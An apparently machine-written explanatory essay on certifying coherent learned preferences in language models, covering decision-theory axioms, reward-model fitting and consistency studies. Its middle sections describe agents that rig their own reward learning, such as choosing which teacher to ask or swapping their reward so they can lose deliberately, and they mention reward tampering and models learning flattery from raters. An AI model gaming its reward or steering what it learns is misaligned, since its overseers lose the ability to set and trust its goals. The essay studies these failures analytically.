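# Can training procedures be certified to yield coherent learned preferences?

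## What would be certified: preferences, coherence and kinds of guarantee

A large language model, a program that produces text one fragment (a "token") at a time, is first trained to predict human writing. Further training changes which answers it favours, which requests it grants and, when it works as an agent with tools, which actions it takes. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, supplies standards for whether a set of choices is coherent. The question is whether anyone can guarantee that a model meets such a standard, by showing something about either the training procedure before it runs or the model that comes out.

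A guarantee of coherent preferences must state which standard applies and whose choices have to meet it, since training involves human judges and a scoring model as well as the model that people end up using. It must also state whether it rests on a proof about the training procedure or a test of the procedure's output.

### Preferences and the four axioms

Here, a preference means a disposition to choose one option over another. Many economists favour this behavioural definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. The behavioural definition is more practical for language models because evaluators can observe a model's choices but have no agreed way to determine its judgments.

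Options may be plain outcomes or lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities. Write $A \succeq B$ when the agent prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. The classical axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two options, $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$.
- Transitivity: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
- Continuity: if $A \succeq B \succeq C$, then the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C.
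- Independence: $A \succeq B$ exactly when the agent weakly prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above zero.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that these axioms have a numerical equivalent. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$, an assignment of a number to each outcome, such that

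$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_o L(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o M(o)\,u(o),$$

where $L(o)$ is the probability that lottery L yields outcome o. In words, the agent always goes for the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, reports proofs of both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the mathematics of the theorem is not where a certificate is likely to fail.

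The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the theorem with an agent choosing between holidays. The agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. These numbers summarise the agent's choices and need not be represented anywhere inside it.

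The axioms are not equally compelling. On the behavioural reading, an agent that has to choose satisfies completeness automatically. But a language model can decline to answer, and an evaluator who forbids refusals is imposing completeness. Independence is more contentious. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The first decision differs from the second only by adding a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars to both options, so this pattern violates independence. Maurice Allais introduced examples of this kind in the 1950s, and theorists still disagree about whether such people are making a mistake. A certificate of "coherence" therefore means little unless the axioms are specified.

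### What a cycle costs

The best-known argument for transitivity is that someone with cyclic preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate and three contracts: A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars; B, an associate professorship at 5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate chooses by prestige unless the pay gap is large, and then chooses by pay. So the candidate prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean hands over contract A and then charges 20 dollars for each switch, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A.

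| Switch | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 20 dollars |
| 2 | C | B | 40 dollars |
| 3 | B | A | 60 dollars |

The candidate holds the original contract again, is 60 dollars poorer, and still prefers C to A.

An obvious reply is that a candidate who saw all this coming would take C and stop. Gustafsson agrees, and rearranges the offers. The candidate holds A. The dean first offers to close the matter at once: pay 20 dollars and keep A. If the candidate declines, the dean offers B as a final settlement. If the candidate declines that too, the dean offers to swap A for C. Now reason backwards. At the last offer the candidate would take C. The middle offer is therefore really a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A less 20 dollars, and the candidate pays, although declining every offer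 would have left A in hand for nothing. Foresight does not help here. (The corresponding argument against incomplete preferences is more contested.)

### Choices that come with probabilities

A language model's choices vary. Unless the operator switches off random sampling, the same question can get different answers on different occasions. The usual remedy is to give each option a score $r$ and let the probability of choosing it depend on the gap:

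$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

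Coherence now becomes a constraint on probabilities. If the model picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it must pick A over C 88% of the time, because the gaps between scores add. No set of scores fits a chooser that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. Individual choices can form a cycle even when the scores behind them are perfectly ordered. With gaps of one, one and two points, three independent choices do so about one time in eight, so an evaluator who sees one cycle has not yet found incoherence in this sense.

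In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) use a version of the formula to model the probability that a language model takes a gamble over a sure sum, $\sigma(\tau\,\Delta U + b)$, where $\Delta U$ is the difference in subjective value. When $\tau$ is large, choices are nearly deterministic, close to those the classical axioms describe. A nonzero $b$ represents a bias towards or away from gambling that the difference in value doesn't explain.

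A language model does not automatically satisfy the score formula, even though it computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Those scores depend on the whole prompt, so *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which starts from these token probabilities, rightly treats the axioms as restrictions to test, not as consequences of the architecture. Any single probability fits some gap between two scores, but the formula requires the same $r_A$ whether A competes with B or with C, and whether A is listed first or second.

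### Where the preferences come from, and who has them

Developers build a model's dispositions in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning, often called instruction tuning, then trains it on examples of the answers its developers want. Next, human raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a separate network that scores each answer, typically with the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Lambert describes this last stage as optimising a proxy for human preferences, with a distance penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. His publisher, Manning, says that most of the underlying knowledge comes from pretraining, while the later stages shape style and behaviour. A newer kind of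 training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Preferences turn up in three places along this route, and coherence in one of them does not settle the matter for the others.

We cannot assume that human raters have coherent preferences. In *Lecture 8* on his book's website, Lambert presents the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as the result that justifies fitting a single score, but says that essentially none of its conditions hold in practice. He says raters' preferences drift as they work, depend on framing, and can be intransitive when the material is complex. This is a blunt summary for a lecture, and in the book he makes the milder claim that training from human feedback challenges the theorem's assumptions.

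The reward model is coherent almost by construction. It gives each answer a number, so for any one prompt its ranking is complete (any two answers can be compared) and transitive (the ranking never runs in a circle), however inconsistent the raters were. Some guarantees are therefore weaker than they sound. Li's paper includes a section on reward learning "with provable guarantees", whose central statement is that a reward model fitted to suitable comparison data satisfies the theorem's axioms. The printed code declares that statement with the keyword "axiom", so Lean accepts it without proof. The dataset only has to be non-empty and contain no pair ranked both ways, which still allows a cycle of three answers. The conclusion covers only completeness and transitivity, which any ranking by expected score has anyway.

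The policy is the trained language model seen as a rule from situations to probabilities of actions. Users interact with the policy, so that is what a certificate ought to cover. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores but does not replace it with the scoring function. Some newer methods do not aim at a single score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training set up as a two-player game between policies, whose solution drops transitivity to accommodate cyclic preferences in the population. The survey found no study that had run standard revealed-preference tests on the policies these methods produce.

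### Three things a developer might show

Let $T$ stand for a training procedure, including its data, its settings and its sources of randomness, such as the model's starting weights. Each run of $T$ yields a model $\theta$. Let $V_D(\theta)$ measure how badly that model violates the chosen axioms on a domain $D$ of choices. A procedure certificate is then a proof or a statistical bound of the form

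$$\Pr_{\theta \sim T}\big[\,V_D(\theta) \le \varepsilon\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over training runs, violations on $D$ are at most $\varepsilon$.

A product certificate guarantees that $V_D(\theta) \le \varepsilon$ for one finished model $\theta$. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound that holds at some level of confidence. With a confidence bound, the uncertainty comes from the random choice of evaluation questions, not from variation between training runs.

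A developer might also offer a record, such as a tamper-proof log, proving that it ran $T$ and obtained $\theta$. The record alone does not show that the model is coherent, since a perfectly documented procedure can produce models with cyclic choices every time. It is useful alongside a procedure certificate, because without it a customer cannot tell whether the model on sale came from the certified procedure. The record should also state the number of runs. Suppose $\delta$ is 5% and the developer trains twenty models independently, each with that probability of failure. The chance that at least one is bad is then 64%, and a developer who releases the best performer on some unrelated benchmark may have picked a bad one.

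Every symbol in the formula requires a decision. For $V$, someone must choose the axioms and how to count violations. For transitivity, the measure might be the share of triples that form a cycle. With 100 options there are 161,700 triples, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1% allows 1,617 cycles, and the average doesn't show whether these are scattered or all concern, say, transfers of money. Violations of some axioms can't be counted this way. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity has no content for a finite set of options, so no finite test can detect a violation. He also notes that full expected utility rules out a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which some people would want in a cautious system.

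The choice of $D$ probably matters most, because it fixes the options, the wording and how often each kind of question comes up. Andrews counts it as a violation when rewording a problem changes the answer, but he would test consistency only within a fixed role, such as that of a weather forecaster, since it is unclear why a model's answers should agree across roles. Both decisions are defensible, and each changes what passing the test shows. He also observes that when axioms are necessary and sufficient for rational choice and a model's answers satisfy them, the same data can't support any further objection to its rationality. The model can still violate the axioms on new questions.

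The failure rate $\delta$ describes a population of training runs. A company that trains one flagship model draws from that population once, so a 5% failure rate mostly describes models that will never exist. Changing the data or scale also makes $T$ a new procedure, and the old certificate does not automatically carry over.

### Coherent and terrible

A model's preferences can be coherent without being good. Andrews says of a coherent model's beliefs and utility function that "both could be terrible". For example, an ambulance dispatch system could prefer outcomes in which more patients die, with its utility $u$ equal to the number of deaths. If it can compare any two lotteries, never cycles, and weighs risks by their expected utility, it satisfies all four axioms. Reversing the sign of $u$ gives a system that minimises expected deaths, and both systems would show no violations on any test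 of the axioms. Reversing all of a chooser's preferences generally leaves such results unchanged, because a reversed ordering is still an ordering and a reversed cycle is still a cycle.

A certificate of coherence would be useful mainly for prediction. If Bradley-Terry scores fit a model's choices among 100 options, then 99 score gaps determine the probabilities for all 4,950 pairs, and an inspector who has measured the gaps can predict comparisons that nobody has tried. A dozen well-chosen questions would expose the murderous dispatcher, whereas an incoherent dispatcher could answer the same dozen impeccably and go wrong on the thirteenth. Andrews suggests checking coherence first and then examining which utility functions are consistent with the choices. This order is sensible because no single utility function fits incoherent choices.

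Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues on money pumps that exploit the intransitive preferences of language models. A firm that lets a model trade on its behalf would also like some assurance against such exploitation. But coherence protects a model's pursuit of bad aims as well as good ones, because a coherent system wastes nothing on trades that cancel out. If a developer certified coherence and then skipped inspecting the model's values, the public could end up worse off than with an incoherent model.

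## How learning preferences differs from learning beliefs

In pretraining, developers score a model on how well it predicts text, and only the right probabilities can get the best possible score. The later training that shapes what the model tends to choose has no such guarantee. A prediction has to match something outside the model, the next word of a document, which doesn't depend on what the developers want, but it is much less clear what a preference would have to match.

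### What a good predictor is guaranteed

Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Before each flip a forecaster states a probability $q$ of heads, then pays a penalty of $-\ln q$ if the coin lands heads or $-\ln(1-q)$ if it lands tails. This penalty is the log loss, and pretraining uses the same one, added up over tokens. The average penalty per flip is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

| Stated probability of heads | Average log loss |
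|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.632 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 80% | 0.639 |
| 90% | 0.765 |

The slope of $L$ is zero only where $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, which means $q = 0.7$, so the true probability is the single best answer. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) defines it as a loss for which, whatever probability the forecaster believes, reporting that probability is the only way to minimise the expected loss. Some natural-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty is instead the distance between $q$ and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The average penalty is then $0.7 - 0.4q$, and the forecaster does best by announcing that heads is certain.

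The same reasoning applies to text. A model with the lowest possible loss would assign each token a probability equal to how often it follows the preceding text in the source of the training data. Multiplying these probabilities along a document gives the probability of the whole document. Probabilities computed this way all come from one distribution, so they must be consistent with one another. Even an untrained network is consistent in this way, because its architecture makes the next-token probabilities sum to one, and training then makes them match the data. Real training stops short of the minimum, but the excess loss measures how far the predictions are, on average, from the right ones. Because this is an average, a model with a tiny excess can still predict badly after openings that almost never appear in the data.

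Log loss determines where ideal training ends up. For learners who update by Bayes' theorem, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the starting point matters less and less as observations accumulate. Suppose two observers watch the same sequence of events and initially agree about which events have probability zero. Then, with probability one according to either observer, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. If one observer's probabilities are those of the process that generates the data, the other observer is a learner whose predictions converge to the true probabilities. The learner must initially give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the process, which is a demanding condition once events include whole infinite sequences.

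Two observers of the coin show the effect. One starts by expecting heads half the time, as if they had already seen one head and one tail. The other expects heads a quarter of the time, as if they had already seen 10 heads and 30 tails. When 700 of the next 1,000 flips land heads, their forecasts move to 70.0% and 68.3%. After 10,000 flips with 7,000 heads, the forecasts are 70.0% and 69.8%. An observer who began certain that the coin was fair would still forecast 50%.

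The theorem doesn't show that preferences converge. Of the two ambulance dispatch systems described earlier, one minimises expected deaths and the other maximises them. If both receive the same records of emergency calls, their forecasts of who will die merge, but their choices stay opposed however long the records get. This is because a death that the systems failed to predict is evidence against a forecast, but not against a utility function that counts deaths as a gain.

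### Text is not the world

The guarantee for pretraining also covers only the probabilities that the model assigns to text, not the probabilities stated in the text, because the model predicts what people write. Suppose that A and B are the only candidates in an election. A's supporters write most of the articles headed "Will A win?" and put A's chance at 60%. B's supporters write most of the articles headed "Will B win?" and put B's chance at 60%. A perfect predictor of these articles completes both headlines with 60%, so the chances it states add up to 120% even though the probabilities it assigns to the text are correct.

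In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how often models of that time gave inconsistent probabilities. They asked for forecasts of logically related events in separate queries and checked the answers against ten rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and counted it as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation rule on 58% of pairs built from prediction-market questions and 52% of pairs built from news articles. It failed nearly as often when the second question only reworded the first.

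Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a model more consistent by wrapping it in a program that asks related questions and adjusts the answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. This improved consistency on the rules that the program enforced, but brought no reliable gain on other rules or in accuracy. A model's passing one check is therefore weak evidence that it will pass another. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly.

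Newer models do better, though unevenly. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports how often models make the conjunction error, which is rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made it on 50 English items, and Mistral Large made it on 10%. All five models in the comparison did far worse on dose-response items, with reversals on 28% to 33% of them. A dose-response pattern normally depends on assumptions about causes as well as on probability theory, so I would give those reversals less weight. The conjunction error is also famous, and developers may have trained models to avoid it without improving anything else. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for probabilities of events defined from stock returns and computed the largest profit that a bettor could lock in. They found substantial incoherence,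 which grew when the events had richer logical relations. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

The most careful recent measurements are in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which compared two ways of getting the same probability from a model. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and puts the chance that the source is careful at 60%. It gives a claim from the source a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the claim has a $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 74\%$ chance of being true. If the model gives 66% when asked directly, its answer depends on how the question is broken up.

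Potash gave seven models 1,590 such prompts each, every one in a fresh conversation. The two routes differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 8 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model. He also reworded some questions to distinguish unstable answers from consistent contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, while many of Gemini's persisted. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but not those persistent contradictions in Gemini's answers. All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on artificial test items whose prompts stated every number, so the incoherence comes much more from forming the probabilities than from the arithmetic. The comparison uses only 90 items per model, which is enough to separate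 the best models from the worst but not to rank models with similar results.

It is also unclear whether beliefs belong to a model or to a single running instance of it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) separates a strict test, in which a model gives related probabilities in independent conversations, from a weaker one, in which it gives them all in a single chat and can fit later answers to earlier ones. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that framing effects and apparently incompatible answers are much less common in the most capable models. It also reports that a model's beliefs shift meaningfully as it reasons, so it can make sense to ascribe them to one running instance and not to the underlying model. A certificate that ascribes beliefs or preferences to the trained model assumes that they belong to the model as a whole. Stated beliefs also may not be the ones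 that guide action. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether beliefs are coherent separately from whether actions follow them, because a decision maker could act faithfully on beliefs that break the probability axioms.

How a learner updates is a further test. A Bayesian's forecast today equals the average of the forecasts they expect to make tomorrow. Someone who expects to be more confident after the next observation, whatever it turns out to be, should be more confident already. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes the property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning when the order of the data doesn't matter, and cites earlier experiments in which language models violated it. The discussion below applies the same condition to what an agent is learning to want.

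### Learning about preferences and acquiring them

"Preference learning" can mean learning what someone else prefers or acquiring preferences of one's own. In reward learning, which is the first kind, a system uses someone's choices to infer a function that scores outcomes as that person would. For example, a travel assistant may conclude that its user prefers trains to planes without preferring trains itself. This conclusion is a belief, and it can be false. The user's later bookings are evidence about it, and a developer can score the assistant's forecasts of those bookings with a proper scoring rule.

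Fine-tuning changes the model's own dispositions. If training leaves a model inclined to choose trains, that inclination isn't a mistake about any fact. If the developers wanted a model that chooses planes, the training failed by a standard they chose. They could have used the same algorithm with the opposite standard.

The distinction is a little less clear for supervised fine-tuning. It usually minimises log loss on example answers, so it does have a target, and the proof about the coin applies to it. The proof guarantees faithful copying, so if every example were replaced with its opposite, equally perfect training would instil the opposite dispositions. Training from human feedback combines reward learning, which fits a reward model, with fine-tuning, which trains a policy against that model.

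Learning a reward function and pursuing it are separate processes if an agent finishes the first before starting the second, but they mix when it does both at the same time.

### Agents that steer what they learn

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses such agents using the example of a child who asks either their mother or their father for career advice. The parent's answer, "banker" or "doctor", fixes the child's reward function. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child earns 10 under the banker function $R_B$ and only 1 under the doctor function $R_D$. The child asks whichever parent offers the higher expected reward, scoring each possible answer by the reward function it would install.

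Write $h$ for a complete history of actions and observations, and $P(R \mid h)$ for the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after that history. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule $\eta$, linking environments to reward functions, for which

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible environments. The environment then fixes the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. A process is riggable if the average reward function that the agent can expect to end up with depends on the agent's policy. What the child believes about the parents decides which kind of process this is.

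| What the child believes | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, each at even odds | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
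| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

When the parents agree, there is already a fact about which career is right, and asking either of them reveals it. When they answer independently, the child can't shift the average result by choosing whom to ask. But in the riggable case, where the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask determines the result, and no earlier fact does. Armstrong and colleagues then subtract 1 from the reward for asking the mother, whichever reward function the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because that brings a reward of 9 and asking the father would bring only 1. Yet under each of the two reward functions, taken by itself, asking the mother is the worse choice.

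They also trained simulated agents on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope, where every step costs 0.1. In the riggable case, the agent walked to the mother, who was certain to answer "banker", and then back to the money, for a total of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the banker function. In another version, both parents would have answered "doctor", and the agent avoided them. Without an answer, it valued the money at 5 instead of 10 and took it, for a nominal total of 4.9. Under the doctor function, which it would have learned from either parent, it earned −0.1.

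These agents are coherent even though they learn badly. Each one maximises the expected value of a single fixed function, which scores every history using the reward function learned in that history. Ideal maximisers of such a function satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms over lotteries of histories. Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the fixed function whether the learning process was riggable. An agent that chooses its teachers for the answers they will give would therefore qualify for a coherence certificate.

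Reward learning behaves like belief updating when it is uninfluenceable. Unriggability alone guarantees the martingale property, meaning that whatever the agent does, its current average reward function equals the average of its later ones. But the agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

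As a partial converse, Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function, after every history, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. That uninfluenceable process can be artificial. In the one they construct for the child with independent parents, the true reward function in the world where both parents would answer "banker" is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, an implausible description of a good career.

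Their remedy is to make the target counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging a note is useless, because the note carries no information about what would have happened then. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the developers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Developers usually want to keep correcting their systems, which is in tension with making learning work like belief updating.

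### Keeping preferences out of the predictor

A developer could train a system only to predict and leave the preferences to a separate decision rule, or could embed preferences in the loss. Gans proves a theorem in favour of the first design. With the 70% coin, a developer who worries about missing heads might double the penalty for surprise when the coin lands heads. The best report then rises from 70% to $1.4/1.7$, or about 82%. If training required no resources, this would do no harm, because anyone who knew the weights could recover the 70%. But it does, and the weights also change how much the predictor gains by drawing fine distinctions.

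The theorem concerns an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Let $Q_0$ be the belief produced by a predictor trained with a strictly proper loss and $Q_1$ the belief produced with preferences embedded. Both vary from case to case, and both average out to the base rate. Let $V(q)$ be the best expected payoff available to someone who holds belief $q$ and picks the best action. Then for every decision problem about that outcome,

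$$\mathbb{E}[V(Q_0)] \ge \mathbb{E}[V(Q_1)].$$

Gans makes three assumptions. The first is that training acts as if it chose the spread of beliefs that minimises expected loss plus a cost of learning, with the same cost function under both losses. The second is that embedding preferences lowers the marginal gain from more informative beliefs. The third is that the two predictors are comparable, meaning that one set of beliefs is a more spread-out version of the other. Together, these assumptions imply that embedding preferences makes beliefs cluster more closely around the base rate. Since $V$ is convex, more spread-out beliefs are worth at least as much in every decision problem.

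Suppose a clinic screens 100 patients, 20 of whom have a disease. Missing a case carries a penalty of 3 and treating a healthy patient a penalty of 1, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 25%. A predictor trained with a proper loss gives half the patients a probability of 10% and the other half 30%. The clinic treats the second half, which means it treats 35 healthy patients and misses 5 cases, for a total penalty of 50. Now suppose preferences embedded in the predictor shift these probabilities to 16% and 24%. Both are below 25%, so the clinic treats nobody and misses all 20 cases, for a total penalty of 60.

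The theorem depends on assumptions that can fail. For weighted log loss, the condition about informative beliefs holds only if neither weight exceeds 1, and common weighting schemes exceed that limit. Comparability can fail when the costs of learning have several dimensions. The theorem also assumes that people apply the best decision rule without effort. Gans cites work by Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists who overrode confident, well-calibrated predictions with worse judgments of their own. He shows that embedding can do better when attention is costly enough.

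The design that the theorem favours makes coherence easy to obtain, although coherence isn't part of the theorem. If a program takes one fixed utility function, computes expected utilities from one consistent set of probabilities and picks the option with the highest, its choices satisfy the axioms by construction, though somebody still has to supply the utility function. Training from human feedback does the opposite, as Gans observes, by building a particular weighting of goals into the generator.

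### What a preference-forming process could be reliable at

Alvin Goldman argued in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979) that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as eyesight in good light but not wishful thinking. A procedure certificate similarly bases confidence in a model on the success rate of the training that produced it. But a preference for tea over coffee is neither true nor false, so an account of preferences like Goldman's needs a different measure of success.

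Coherence is the easiest candidate to define, but it is also easy to achieve in worthless ways. An agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies all four axioms, with every utility equal to zero, much as the forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation check. A process that always produced the death-maximising dispatcher would score 100% on coherence. Truth is harder to achieve by accident, because a process that produces mostly true beliefs about a varied world must be responding to the world somehow, whereas a process can produce coherent preferences without responding to anything.

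Fidelity to a target is a closer analogue of truth. A preference can match or fail to match a target, such as a written specification or the considered wishes of a particular user, and developers can test this, at least on samples. But fidelity can conflict with coherence. If the people whose wishes form the target prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a model cannot both match them faithfully and choose transitively. A developer might also certify fidelity to a target that nobody should have chosen. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) distinguish what people prefer, what some procedure such as a referendum selects, and what is actually good. They remark that sociopaths and sadists have preferences too, and that humanity's moral record gives little reason to assume that matching its preferences would prevent catastrophe.

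*A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) by Richard Brandt proposes a test that needs no outside target. It counts a desire as rational if the desire would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. A craving for cigarettes might fade under that treatment, while love for one's children would not. The test improves on coherence alone because many desires depend on false beliefs, but a thoroughly informed dispatcher could still want deaths and pass it. Vividness can also change desires without improving them. Someone who pictures digestion in enough detail may lose the wish to dine with friends, even though the dinner would be just as good. This problem is worse for a language model, because the training that formed its preferences also formed its way of reflecting on them. If a developer rewarded a model for endorsing its own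 dispositions, its endorsement would carry almost no information.

The remaining candidate is that a good process tracks what is valuable. Peter Railton gives the best reason to think that desires can do this. In "Moral Realism" (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would make him worse and clear liquids would help. If he happens to drink clear liquids and feels better, he may come to want them without learning the diagnosis. His desire would then have responded, through trial and feedback, to a fact about what is good for him, much as a belief responds to evidence. Reinforcement learning works in a broadly similar way, so one might hope that enough experience would correct a model's preferences too.

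In Lonnie's case, feeling better is the standard that corrects his craving, and he did not learn that standard on the trip. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) develops this point into a regress. We naturally explain how someone acquires a new ultimate goal as a kind of learning, but learning needs something to optimise, and an ultimate goal was supposed to supply that. De Font-Reaulx answers that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind is trying to estimate, much as the image on the retina is evidence about distance. An agent built this way has no reason to press a button that floods it with reward, since it would only be giving itself false evidence. Its learning is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because its actions can't change the hidden quantity.

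This restores a conditional convergence result for preferences. De Font-Reaulx states that a Bayesian agent's estimates converge on basic value if its model is well specified and the evidence doesn't systematically mislead. In his example of failure, basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sugar, so the estimates don't converge on basic value. Human approval could mislead a language model in the same way if raters reliably enjoy flattery more than accuracy. More data would then settle the model more firmly on the wrong target. Even successful convergence establishes less than Railton wanted, because de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in a mind. His example is Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and we can explain Kurt's whole psychology without supposing that anything in the world is holy.

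Dale and Saad raise the possibility that the standard itself came from a process that tracks nothing. In a thought experiment they adapt from Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The discovery takes away your reason for holding the belief, though it doesn't show that the belief is false. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. They claim that people lack justification for their values because natural selection shaped those values and does not track moral truth. A parallel argument about a language model hardly needs evolution, since its developers know that training selected its dispositions for high scores. Unless high scores go with what is valuable, those dispositions lack justification, as the baobab belief does. If natural selection shaped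 the human preferences behind the scores, the argument applies to the training target as well.

How much this matters depends on the debunking argument. Dale and Saad call the standing of such arguments extremely controversial, and they consider the ones that target all values at once the least plausible. Narrower ones challenge particular values, such as retribution or bias towards one's own species, and a developer could respond by correcting those values before using them as a training target. Some philosophers hold that moral facts depend on human attitudes, in which case evolution shaped the facts along with the values, and there may be no independent moral facts that the values fail to match. Debunking arguments don't affect coherence, since even preferences from a pill can satisfy every axiom. But Dale and Saad also point out that an AI system might change its own values after encountering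 a debunking argument, whether or not the argument is sound. A certificate issued before that change would describe preferences the system no longer has.

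## Learning a reward model from human comparisons

Developers fit a reward model by turning people's choices between pairs of answers into scores. The scores are guaranteed to be coherent, but the guarantee has little value because it holds whatever people chose.

### From choices to scores

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Developers use existing models to generate several answers to a prompt and ask a rater to rank them. They split the ranking into pairs, so four ranked answers yield six comparisons. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

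Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In comparison $i$, let $y_i^+$ be the answer the rater chose and $y_i^-$ the one they rejected. Developers adjust the network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry likelihood, the probability that the formula assigns to all the observed choices together. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

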